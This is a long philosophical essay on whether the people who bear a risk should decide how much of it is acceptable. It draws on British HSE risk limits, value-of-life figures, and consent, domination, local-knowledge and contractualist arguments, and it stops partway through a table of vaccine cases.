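# Should the people who bear a risk decide how much of it is acceptable?

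## What is an acceptable level of risk, and who sets it now?

An acceptable level of risk is the highest chance of a given harm that a person or public body will tolerate in return for an activity's benefits. Governments set such levels for factories, power stations and polluted land, and now face the same task with AI systems. In practice, regulators, ministers and judges set most of these levels. A rival view, found in moral philosophy and even in some regulators' own documents, is that the people who would suffer the harm should make the final decision.

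Canvey Island, on the Thames, is an example of how the decision is usually made. A major accident at a group of industrial installations there could have killed many nearby residents at once. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later based a general rule on that judgement. The rule, which appears in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if experts estimate its frequency at more than one in 5,000 a year.

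That rule has two parts, a probability (one in 5,000 a year) and a severity (50 deaths). HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) defines risk as the two taken together. Many analysts multiply them to get the expected harm, here 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year, or one death a century on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the use of "risk" for expected harm to a 1975 American study of reactor safety and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Expected harm is a handy number, but it is the same for the Canvey accident as for a machine with a one in 100 chance each year of killing a single operator, and few people would regard the two as the same problem. It also doesn't reflect whether the people in danger agreed to be there.

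Risk assessment means estimating how often an accident will happen, say once in 5,000 years, and risk management means deciding whether that is too often, or often enough to require a thicker wall. At Canvey, assessors made the estimates and ministers made the decisions. HSE admits that the line between assessment and management is often very hard to draw, and philosophers dispute whether experts can assess risk without bringing in their own values.

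### Who decides, who bears the harm, who benefits

Someone who spends five hours every weekend climbing rock faces alone runs a risk of death of about one in 100 a year, according to HSE's figures. That is ten times the highest risk the regulator will tolerate for ordinary workers, but nobody stops her. Leaving her family aside, she is the only person who decides whether to climb, bears the risk and gets the pleasure.

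The chemical plant's neighbours are the risk bearers, the people who would suffer the harm if it occurred. The beneficiaries are the people who gain from the plant, such as its owners and customers, and many of them live well out of range. A third group, ministers and inspectors, decides how much risk is acceptable. HSE gives the similar example of a dam, which endangers the people near it and serves people further away. (In 1963, water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people.) HSE writes that once society regulates a risk, "the relevant judgements cease to be in the hands of the individuals" who bear it.

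The neighbours also differ from one another. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) compares a middle-aged worker who chose a house by the plant gate for its low price and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived next door. The child had no choice and may gain nothing from the plant, yet a limit on the risk at the boundary fence treats the two identically.

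Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, takes this as a reason to distrust the idea of an acceptable level. People accept courses of action that carry risks, rather than risks in isolation. The same driver who overtakes a slow car on Monday may put off driving on Saturday until the bars have closed and the drunks are home. Fischhoff quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which surveyed existing standards and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. He proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for each member of society. This protects individuals much better than adding up gains and losses across a population, where a large gain for many can outweigh a disaster for a few.

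But Fischhoff does not let those individuals decide. Some pollutants reach everyone on the planet, and nobody can interview everyone about everything, so he would rely on general guidance about the trade-offs most people would accept. He says his scheme is meant to serve the public but cannot be run by it. A decision can therefore centre on risk bearers' interests while giving them very little power over it.

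### The numbers in use

HSE uses three figures for the annual risk of death. The most it will tolerate is one in 1,000 for any substantial group of workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. Below one in a million, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable and sees no reason for further improvements that cost money. It calls a risk between the upper limit and one in a million "tolerable", a weaker term than "acceptable". People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of the benefits, and they expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

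HSE based the figures on risks that people already ran. It found that one in 1,000 was about the most that large groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran more. For the public, HSE divided that figure by ten and noted that the result matched the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not change how most people behave. Accident statistics can't show, however, whether a miner accepted the danger of the coalface or simply needed the wage.

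The public had a limited part in this. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station, had recommended that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. A working group under HSE's director general then drafted the nuclear document. Its members included the head of the national radiation protection board, an Oxford psychologist and the chairman of an industrial gas company. Judging by the list, nobody appears to have been included to represent people living near a plant. HSE invited comments on the first version and published them all. At a later inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, the inspector, Michael Barnes, proposed a public limit ten times stricter, one in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it thought operators could achieve it, and kept one in 10,000 for everything else. When it extended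 the framework to other industries, it received just over 150 responses, mostly favourable.

The limits "rarely bite", in HSE's phrase, because most industries are far safer than the limits require. The death rate in British construction was about one in 21,000 in 1999/2000, and HSE (2026) counted 126 workers killed in work-related incidents in the whole of Great Britain in 2025/26. HSE also uses different figures in different circumstances. It advises against building new homes near a chemical plant if the residents' yearly risk of death would exceed ten in a million, since refusing permission costs little compared with rebuilding a plant. Although HSE calculates this figure somewhat differently from the general limit, a family already living beside a plant may have to tolerate about ten times the risk that would count against a new house nearby.

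American rules for badly polluted land use lifetime risks instead of annual ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a cleanup should generally leave a person with an added lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and officials start from the stricter end when no other adequate standard applies. Spread over 70 years, one in 10,000 is about one in 700,000 a year, which is close to the level at which the British regulator stops asking for further action to reduce risk. The comparison is rough, because the American figure counts cancers and the British one counts deaths. The EPA set this range by regulation, and residents get at least 30 days to comment on the plan for their own site. "Community acceptance" is one of nine criteria for choosing a remedy, but it is classed among the "modifying criteria", and the agency in charge makes the final selection.

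In Britain, the operator of a plant that stays under the limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The meaning of that phrase comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Judges chose this test, the operator is the first to apply it, and the neighbours have no fixed role in it.

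Weighing deaths against money requires putting a price on preventing a death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million. The figure reflects what many people together would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

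Suppose a plant has 5,000 neighbours, each with a one in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident there this year. A new containment wall would halve that chance, cutting expected deaths from 0.5 a year to 0.25. At the American value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the wall is worth $3.55 million a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, which makes the same wall worth £566,000 a year, several times less at any recent exchange rate. Under the British test, the operator would still have to build the wall if it cost £600,000 a year, since that is only slightly more than the benefit. At £20 million a year, the operator could probably refuse. Somebody has to decide where between those sums the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

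Officials chose the American value for a prevented death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set it at $9.1 million "on the basis of the best available evidence", and the department has since adjusted it for prices and incomes. The figure that the British Treasury recommends starts from a 1990s survey of the public, which *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes as "a very small sample-survey". Thomas (2019), a critic who promotes a rival method, puts the sample at 167 people. A survey of this kind measures what people would pay for a little more safety, not whether they think the plant should be there.

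An agency can also stop using such values. In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would no longer calculate the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, and would count only the costs to industry (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The people who breathe the air had no more control over this change than over the original method.

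### How much say, and the claim itself

"Having a say" covers powers of very different strength. The weakest is being heard, which means officials must read what people send but may then do as they planned. The American residents with 30 days to comment have this power, as did HSE's 150 respondents. A vote is stronger because it counts towards the result whether or not anyone finds it persuasive, but the other voters can outnumber the people at risk. A veto lets its holder stop a proposal whatever everyone else thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if imposing a risk required everyone's actual consent, any resident could forbid anyone else to drive a car in town.

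Neighbours with a veto can only respond to a company's plans, and they can only make things safer or leave them as they are. Setting the limit gives them more power, because they choose the number in advance and might choose a looser one than the regulator's. A town that badly wanted the jobs could accept a risk of one in 5,000 where HSE would insist on one in 10,000.

The claim that risk bearers should decide how much risk is acceptable has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, they alone set the limit, and no regulator, minister or court may overrule them merely because it thinks the limit too strict or too lax. People who benefit but don't bear the risk can only try to persuade them or offer them money. In the weak form, no limit is legitimate without the risk bearers' authorisation, but they can let a regulator or parliament choose it, as a patient lets a surgeon operate.

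HSE comes close to the strong form in the introduction to its nuclear document, where it says that experts alone cannot settle whether a risk is tolerable and that the people exposed to the risk have the final say. A few pages later, however, it says that the decision whether to run major risks can only be made through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts, which is the weak form at most.

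Under the strong form, ministers had no right to call the risk at Canvey Island tolerable, however carefully they judged it. Under the weak form, they had that right if the islanders had authorised them to judge, which is hard to tell. The islanders could vote in general elections, but so could millions of people who lived nowhere near the installations. If voting is enough authorisation, the weak form rules out almost nothing that an elected government does, but if each person within range of the blast must specifically agree, every one of them has a veto.

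## Why would bearing a risk give someone a right to decide about it?

An accident on Canvey Island would have killed residents, but that alone did not entitle them to decide whether to run the risk. Airline passengers would die if both engines failed, and nobody thinks they should vote on when to replace the engines. Philosophers and economists have offered four main reasons for giving risk bearers a say. Two are about what other people owe them. Nobody may harm them without their consent, and nobody should hold unchecked power over them. The other two are about making better decisions. Risk bearers may know things that officials don't, and they may take more care than people who are not at risk. Only the consent argument, in its strictest version, would give them a veto.

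### Harm and consent

The argument from consent has two premises:

1. Nobody may harm another person without her consent.
2. If it would be wrong to harm her in some way, it is also wrong to put her at risk of that harm.
3. So nobody may put another person at risk without her consent.

If this is right, every neighbour of a chemical plant has a veto.

The first premise needs exceptions, such as self-defence, but few people would reject it. The second raises more problems. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that many philosophers accept a right against risk, but that attempts to state it precisely face "a series of notorious puzzles".

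The American libertarian Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. He considered a cut-off based on expected harm. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a single penny violates the owner's rights, so the cut-off can hardly be higher than a penny. But a driver who passes a parked car worth $20,000, with a one in a million chance of wrecking it, imposes an expected loss of two cents. By this measure, she has done something worse than the theft. Nozick could not find a principled place to draw the line.

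Nozick listed three ways of treating a risky act. A society could punish it even when nobody gets hurt, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone actually harmed, or allow it if he compensates everyone exposed. The second and third rules give people compensation but no say in whether the act goes ahead. Nozick also noted that a society might permit mines and railways because they are valuable, while banning a game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to passers-by. Somebody has to judge which activities are valuable enough, and a right against risk doesn't determine who that should be.

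Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, distinguished infringing a right from violating it. If I break into your cabin to save a dying hiker, I infringe your property right but don't violate it, because I have a good enough reason. She also doubted that people have a general right against risk. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research plan by the philosopher Hecht, summarizes her view that such a right would need a vague threshold and would create endless further rights.

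Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful. He imagines that Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and Smith, on a whim, points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The gun is empty, so Jones was never in danger. Steigleder argues that Smith still wronged him, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the gun might be loaded. He concludes that everyone has a right that others not expose them to relevant risks "without sufficient reasons". He adds that everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. I think a rights theory has to end up roughly here, but the right against being exposed to risk doesn't give people a veto. A plant owner with sufficient reasons could respect that right without asking the neighbours.

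Perhaps imposing a risk on people wrongs them unless they agree to it. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that it limits their autonomy by taking away safe options, just as a hidden trap takes away a safe route whether or not the walker knows about it. This would explain why a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people she passed.

On Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, a review of Oberdiek's work tests the idea that imposing a risk on someone reduces her autonomy by removing options. Someone aims a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a diner who never notices, and the hammer falls on an empty chamber. The diner has the same options afterwards as before, so it is hard to see what autonomy she lost. A second contributor compares a gun that will kill a woman only if she stays in her chair with a device that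 will kill her only if she leaves it. The device removes far more of her options, but if she was planning to stay put, the gun is surely the graver threat. Steigleder objects that holes dug for roadworks also restrict where pedestrians can walk, yet they have no complaint if the workers have fenced the holes and left a safe way round. In all three cases the danger seems to matter more than the number of options.

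Even if Oberdiek is right that imposing a risk on people takes away some of their options, that loss could be made up for without giving them a vote. For example, a company could pay for a neighbour to move somewhere equally good. But Oberdiek also argues that imposing a risk means claiming authority over someone else's life, and paying for the move would not answer that objection.

Other philosophers let the strength of the right vary. David McCarthy makes it depend on the expected harm, so a one in 10,000 chance of death gives a neighbour a right one ten-thousandth as strong as her right against certain death. Sufficiently important goals can outweigh that right. In the Stockholm University plan, Hecht objects that this ignores how much the particular person cares about her safety. Hecht would treat her risk attitude, meaning how much average gain she would give up to avoid the worst outcomes,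 as evidence of how much she cares, and would adjust the strength of her right to match. Officials would then have to find out the neighbours' risk attitudes, which is a reason to hear from them, though a questionnaire might be enough. A keen rock climber would also have a weaker right against the plant than the timid man next door. Hecht acknowledges that this kind of account has problematic implications.

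The argument from consent therefore supports a veto only if the right not to be put at risk is close to absolute, and an absolute right would forbid almost every activity (the paralysis problem). If good reasons can outweigh the right, the neighbours are owed a justification, often compensation, and probably a hearing.

### Living at someone else's discretion

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In March 2020, office cleaners in San Francisco learned that their employers had not told them that people with the new coronavirus had used the rooms they were sent into. Ms. Carrion, a cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup, said she would not have gone to her shift if she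 had known.

Neither the boy nor Ms. Carrion came to any harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the company and the employers wronged them anyway. Their reasoning comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy (unconnected with the American party) that treats freedom as independence from other people's power. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master, who lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Applied to risk, the argument is:

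1. One person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will and without answering for it.
2. Someone who can expose her to serious risk on those terms has this power, since he controls what she can safely do.
3. Domination wrongs her even if no harm follows.
4. So the people exposed to a serious risk should have some control over those who impose it.

This explains the lucky cases better than Oberdiek's account does. The diner's options may return to normal once the gunman has gone, but if he can come back whenever he likes, she is still at his mercy. It also explains why people resent a risk their boss chose for them more than an equal risk they ran through their own carelessness. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, no law in Arizona required anyone to consult the residents, and companies had moved their tests there from California to avoid stricter rules.

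Maheshwari and Nyholm propose giving risk bearers a role in decisions and a chance to contest them, put forward alternatives and hold those responsible to account. They leave the details open. I think they are right not to ask for a veto, because a neighbour who could close a plant for any reason, or none, would hold the sort of unchecked power over its workers that republicans dislike. But the argument seems to require more than a hearing, since an official who only has to hear the neighbours can still decide at his own discretion. The neighbours need a way to change the result, such as an appeal to a body that can reverse his decision, or votes on the committee that grants the licence.

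One objection is that the cleaners' employers already dominated them by controlling their pay and hours, so their exposure to the virus was only another result of that domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a new risk can give employers power over a part of workers' lives, such as health, that they did not control before.

Maheshwari and Nyholm have more difficulty with harmless activities such as throwing a frisbee in a park, which also exposes strangers to a slight risk at the thrower's discretion. They accept that this may involve a little domination, but say that the benefits of letting people play outweigh it, whereas the benefits in Chandler do not. That verdict is sensible, but it leaves open who should do the weighing, which the argument was supposed to help settle.

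Children are an even harder case. Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that republican freedom is an ideal for dealings between adults, and that a parent who smokes in a small flat wrongs his children for some other reason, such as a failure of care. The child in Fischhoff's example, who lives beside the plant because her parents could not afford to leave, has at least as strong a complaint as the adults on the street. A theory about control is of little use to her unless someone exercises that control on her behalf.

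### Knowing where the shoe pinches

Aristotle, in the *Politics*, considered the view that only experts should judge the work of other experts. He answered that in some crafts the user is the better judge. The householder knows more than the builder about whether the house is good, the helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest rather than the cook judges the feast. John Dewey, the American philosopher, made a similar point in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927): the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where. As an argument about risk, this becomes:

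1. Whoever decides how much risk is acceptable should understand what the risk and its harms mean for the people exposed.
2. Those people understand this better than anyone else.
3. So they should decide.

Taken alone, this argument from local knowledge supports a right to be heard, and a duty on officials to ask good questions, but not a right to decide. A shoemaker can ask the wearer where the shoe pinches and then mend it himself, and Dewey thought the shoemaker might be the best judge of the remedy. Similarly, if neighbours know that the only road out floods in winter, the regulator needs that information before approving an evacuation plan, but he can get it by listening to them.

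There is also a difference between a tight shoe and an unlikely explosion. Aristotle's householder has lived in the house. Neighbours who face a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death have not experienced the accident, and most of them never will, so living there teaches them very little about whether the true figure is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. They do know what they would lose, whether they can sleep, and how much they would give up to feel safe. (How often local people have also been right about the facts is a separate matter.)

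Dewey also thought that a class of experts would drift away from the public, acquire interests of its own, and lose the knowledge it needed to serve everyone else. If he is right, it isn't enough for officials to listen to risk bearers, who also need some power to make sure that officials keep asking. A vote would give them this power, because an official who can lose his job over a flooded road has a reason to find out about it. But this version of the argument depends on how officials behave as well as on what neighbours know.

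### Making deciders bear the risk

The last argument is about incentives:

1. People who gain from a risky activity and escape its harm will take too much risk.
2. People who would suffer the harm have a reason to be careful.
3. So the people who would suffer the harm should decide.

Suppose a company saves £1 million a year by neglecting maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would do £500 million of damage, mostly to the neighbours, but the company would go bankrupt after paying £20 million. The neglect therefore adds £5 million a year in expected damage, of which the company would pay only £200,000. The company comes out £800,000 a year ahead, so a manager who looks only at its accounts will neglect the maintenance.

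In *The Skin in the Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2014), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage. Their model is the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law under which a builder was put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows far more than the owner about the foundations and can easily hide a weakness there, so an inspection may miss it. If his own life is at stake, he has a reason not to hide it. Taleb and Sandis add that exposure to harm removes reckless people from the trade, which a fine paid by somebody else would not do.

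Taleb and Sandis want the people who make decisions to bear the risk, which is different from saying that the people who bear a risk should decide about it. Their rule gives the owner of the house no say in how deep the foundations are or how much risk of collapse is acceptable. Similarly, if the company's owners had to pay the first £200 million of any damage themselves, neglect would cost them an expected £2 million a year, and they would repair the pipes without consulting the neighbours. A director who must live beside his own plant shares the risk, but his neighbours have no more power than before. If the neighbours won the right to set the limit while he stayed in his house in the hills, they would have that power, but he would not share the risk. The two demands amount to the same thing only when one person both makes the decision and bears the risk, as the solitary climber does.

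The inference is also faulty because people who bear the harm and get none of the benefit will accept too little risk, just as people who escape the harm will accept too much. A thousand villagers below a proposed dam, who will get none of its electricity, have good reason to refuse it even if it would power a million homes. If incentives are the concern, the best decider is someone who faces the gains and the losses in roughly their true proportions. This concern could justify giving the villagers a share of the profits, or a vote alongside the people who want the power, but it doesn't support leaving the decision to the villagers alone.

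### The rejected suitors

Many people would skip all four arguments and say that the plant affects the neighbours' lives, so they should have a say. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, calls this a very basic intuition about what democracy is good for. Without a say in decisions that significantly affect me, I am likely to be at the mercy of forces I can barely control.

Nozick argued against the idea that people have a right to a say in decisions that greatly affect them. Suppose four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all their lives, perhaps more than any law ever will, yet nobody would suggest that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Most of the musicians in the conductor Arturo Toscanini's orchestra would have had to take worse jobs if he retired, but Nozick thought this gave them no right to a say in his retirement. Likewise,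 if you lend some people your bus for a year and they come to depend on it, they do not get a vote on whether you take it back. He thought every important decision is either one that the decider has a right to make, like the woman's, or one that nobody may make because it violates the rights of the people affected, like a decision to kill them. He doubted that this left any significant decisions for a right to a say to cover.

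The suitors do show that being affected by a decision, even profoundly, is not enough to give someone a right to a say in it. The example is less helpful for the plant. The woman takes nothing from the men that was ever theirs, whereas an explosion would take the neighbours' lives, and Nozick himself counts killing and maiming among the things that rights forbid. A plant that will probably never explode is harder to place in either of his two groups, because we would have to know how large a risk violates a person's rights, and he admitted earlier in the book that he could not say. So many decisions are left over after all, including those about most of the risks that governments regulate. Somebody must decide how much danger is permissible, and Nozick's examples give us no reason to exclude the people who would bear it.

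Others have tried to repair the general principle. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties the claim to people's essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives. This rules out trivial complaints, but I doubt that it rules out the suitors' claim, since few things shape a life more than marriage. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, confines the principle to the foreseeable effects of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This gives the right answer in both cases, since the state licenses chemical plants but has no authority to choose anyone's husband. But the answer depends on what the law happens to be. If a government took control of marriages, the suitors would apparently acquire a say in how it used that power, when the proper complaint would be that it had the power at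 all.

Carl Cohen, an American philosopher of democracy, raises a different difficulty. In *Democracy* (1971) he defined democracy as government in which the members of a community take part in the decisions that affect them all. On this definition, a person must belong to the community as well as be affected by the decision to have a say. A tourist who spends one night on Canvey Island bears the risk that night, but it would be odd to let him help decide how much risk is acceptable. Membership also gives people equal standing. The islanders belong to the same political community as millions of other Britons, so if their say comes from membership, each islander gets one vote, like everybody else.

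*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that when it seems wrong to affect people without letting them participate, inequality fully explains the wrong, not exclusion itself. On that view, the islanders might have no complaint against a national vote in which they counted equally.

A defender of risk bearers can answer that an equal vote gives them little protection when the stakes are so unequal. Someone in Manchester who votes for cheaper fuel risks nothing if the installations explode. The tourist is also a weaker counterexample than he seems, because one night is less than a three-hundredth of a resident's yearly exposure. But both replies depend on how much each person has at stake, not just on whether the decision affects him. They support giving the islanders a greater say than other people, but don't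 show that the islanders should have the only say.

### Why a patient can refuse and a neighbour can't

In medicine, the person who bears the risk appears to have the last word. When a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 2 per cent chance of killing her and a good chance of curing her, she decides whether to have it. If she refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even if he thinks her foolish. This raises the question of why a town should have less power over a chemical plant than a patient has over an operation.

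A patient has a right to refuse surgery mainly because her risk is separable from other people's. If she refuses, the surgeon can still operate on another patient who minds the odds less. She also receives most of the benefit and most of the harm, so her refusal has little effect on other people. A plant's neighbours, however, all live with the same containment wall. The company cannot build it thick for an anxious family and thin for the family next door who would rather have the jobs, so a household that chose its own level of risk would be choosing for its neighbours too.

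A rule that requires everyone's consent becomes harder to satisfy as more people are affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as "a society of stalemates". Suppose each of 5,000 neighbours is 99.9 per cent likely to agree to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, which is less than 1 per cent. A rule that protects a single patient very well would therefore block almost anything in a town of that size.

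Even in medicine, individual consent is not required when the risk is shared. Health authorities that add fluoride to drinking water do not ask each household for consent, because they cannot treat one home's water without treating the water next door. They rely on a public decision, and people who object have to campaign against it or buy bottled water.

Even in medicine, consent gives a patient less power than the strong form of the claim would give a town. She can refuse an operation, but she cannot order a surgeon to perform one he considers reckless. The practice of informed consent therefore does not support letting a town insist on a looser limit than the regulator's.

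Part of the medical model does apply to risks outside hospitals when one person can refuse the risk without deciding for anyone else. If Ms. Carrion's employer had told her about the infections, she could have stayed at home while another cleaner took the shift for extra pay, although she would have needed some protection against losing her job. But the family in Chandler could not keep the test cars away from their son without keeping them off a street that other people also used, and some of those people may have wanted the cars there.

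## If everyone at risk could refuse, could anything go ahead?

A woman wants to drive to work through a town of 20,000 people. Her brakes might fail, and she might then kill any one of them. If each resident has a right not to be put at any risk of death, each can forbid the trip, and she can forbid all of theirs. This is the paralysis problem. Doody, in *Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, sets it out in steps, roughly as follows:

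1. Each person has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on her.
2. Almost every action imposes some risk of harm on someone.
3. If someone has a right against an action and hasn't waived it, the action is wrong.
4. So almost every action is wrong, except perhaps sitting silent and motionless at home.

The second step is hard to deny, since even toasters can cause fires. Philosophers who want to keep some right against being put at risk therefore weaken the first or third step.

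### Ignoring small risks

The simplest solution is to give people a right only against risks above some threshold, such as a one in a million chance of death. The driver could then set off without asking anyone. Nozick objected that nobody could find a principled place to set the threshold. That may not matter much in practice, since speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too. More seriously, any threshold based on probability gives the wrong answer in some cases.

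Smith supposes that imposing a risk of death below one in 500,000 violates no one's right. A man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his sleeping neighbour. Only one of the revolvers holds a bullet, so the chance of death is one in 600,000, and by this standard he has not violated the neighbour's right. Yet a bystander would surely be allowed to knock the gun out of his hand, and not to use similar force on a man making toast.

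A threshold also favours spreading a danger over more people. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will face a one in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those two risks, only using the pond violates anyone's rights. But using the river will kill one person on average, and if the risks are independent, the chance that it kills at least one is about 63 per cent. A factory could meet such a threshold in the same way, by building a taller chimney to spread its pollution over more people.

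Smith's own solution is to redefine a high risk as one where the harm would be a normal result of the action, meaning that it would need no special explanation. If the man with the revolvers kills his neighbour, nobody has to ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a slice of toast kills the neighbour, people will ask about the wiring and the smoke alarm. Under this definition, spreading the danger doesn't help a polluter. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die, it would be normal for at least one particular person to die, and that person's right is enough to rule out the dumping.

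This gives plausible answers for toast and revolvers, but an awkward one for chemical plants. Neighbours would have a right against fumes that predictably poison a few of them, but perhaps not against an explosion, which usually has a special explanation such as a corroded valve. Smith allows that someone could also accept a probability threshold, but then they would again have to decide where to set it.

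### Paying for the risk

McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk others impose on them, but that the strength of this right depends on the expected harm. A slight benefit is therefore enough to justify a small risk, such as driving past someone. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured man to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

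But even someone who justifiably infringes another person's right owes them something afterwards, just as someone who takes a stranger's medicine in an emergency ought to replace it. Doody objects that the driver would then have to identify and pay an enormous number of people before she could leave the house, which is "its own kind of paralysis".

McCarthy offers a partial answer, based on the two ways to compensate someone for a risk. Suppose I expose you to a one in ten chance of losing $100. I could give you $10 now, or I could promise you $100 only if the loss happens. If you care only about average gains and losses, either makes up for the risk. The promise is far easier to carry out, because when the chance of harm is one in 10,000, paying in advance requires about 10,000 times as many payments. Paying in advance also requires somebody to work out the probability, which the promise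 doesn't.

But the promise is worth its full value only if the person who makes it is certain to pay. A driver with no savings can't promise to cover a lifetime of care for a pedestrian she paralyses. Without insurance, she and everyone else in her position must stay off the road. Compulsory car insurance largely solves this, but it is a public arrangement that no driver or pedestrian could set up alone. Industrial accidents can cause more damage than even compulsory insurance would cover. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of repairable harm if the harm would be more than anyone could realistically repair. A company that would go bankrupt after paying £20 million cannot honestly promise to cover £500 million of damage. Payment also can't compensate a neighbour who is killed, though it may help her children.

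### Trading risks

The driver also has to put up with other people's driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, thinks this is part of the solution. If you and I are each allowed to expose the other to the risk of our driving, we may both gain more than we lose. Hansson holds that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This explains why drivers don't owe every pedestrian a fraction of a penny, and why the man at the river has done wrong, since the people downstream get nothing in return for bearing the risk of his chemical.

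Some people get very little from a particular exchange. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, borrows the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Hansson could reply that the exchange has to cover different kinds of risk and benefit. Jeb's bonfires may endanger his neighbours, and he may benefit from a hospital that receives supplies by air. But somebody then has to decide how many bonfires are a fair exchange for one airliner, and Jeb may value other people's mobility much less than the aviation authority does.

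Someone has to decide whether the system works to Jeb's advantage. If Jeb decides, he has a veto again, and so does everyone else under the flight path. If an official decides, Jeb may get fair terms without having had any say in them.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Under the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. People may object to a rule only on their own behalf, and an objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker called Jones is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and his rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. They should do it even if millions are watching, because no viewer's annoyance compares with Jones's pain and the viewers may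 not add their complaints together.

Reasoning by expected harm adds together the risks to different people, with results that many people find unfair. Hansson asks whether it is better to expose one person to a 0.9 chance of being killed or to expose each of 100 people to a 0.01 chance. The first option causes 0.9 expected deaths and the second causes one, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the first. A contractualist can object that the single person's complaint is 90 times as strong as anyone else's.

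That answer measures complaints by the chances people face beforehand, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. The *ex post* view measures them by how people will end up. The philosopher Johann Frick devised a set of cases to show the difference, and Rüger (2018) describes and criticises them in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In these cases, a virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines.

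| Vaccine | What happens to the million children | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint *ex ante* | Strongest complaint *ex post* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | 0 | Certain paralysis of a leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | 1,000 | A 0.1 per cent chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 survive in full health, and 1,000 children already known by name die | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

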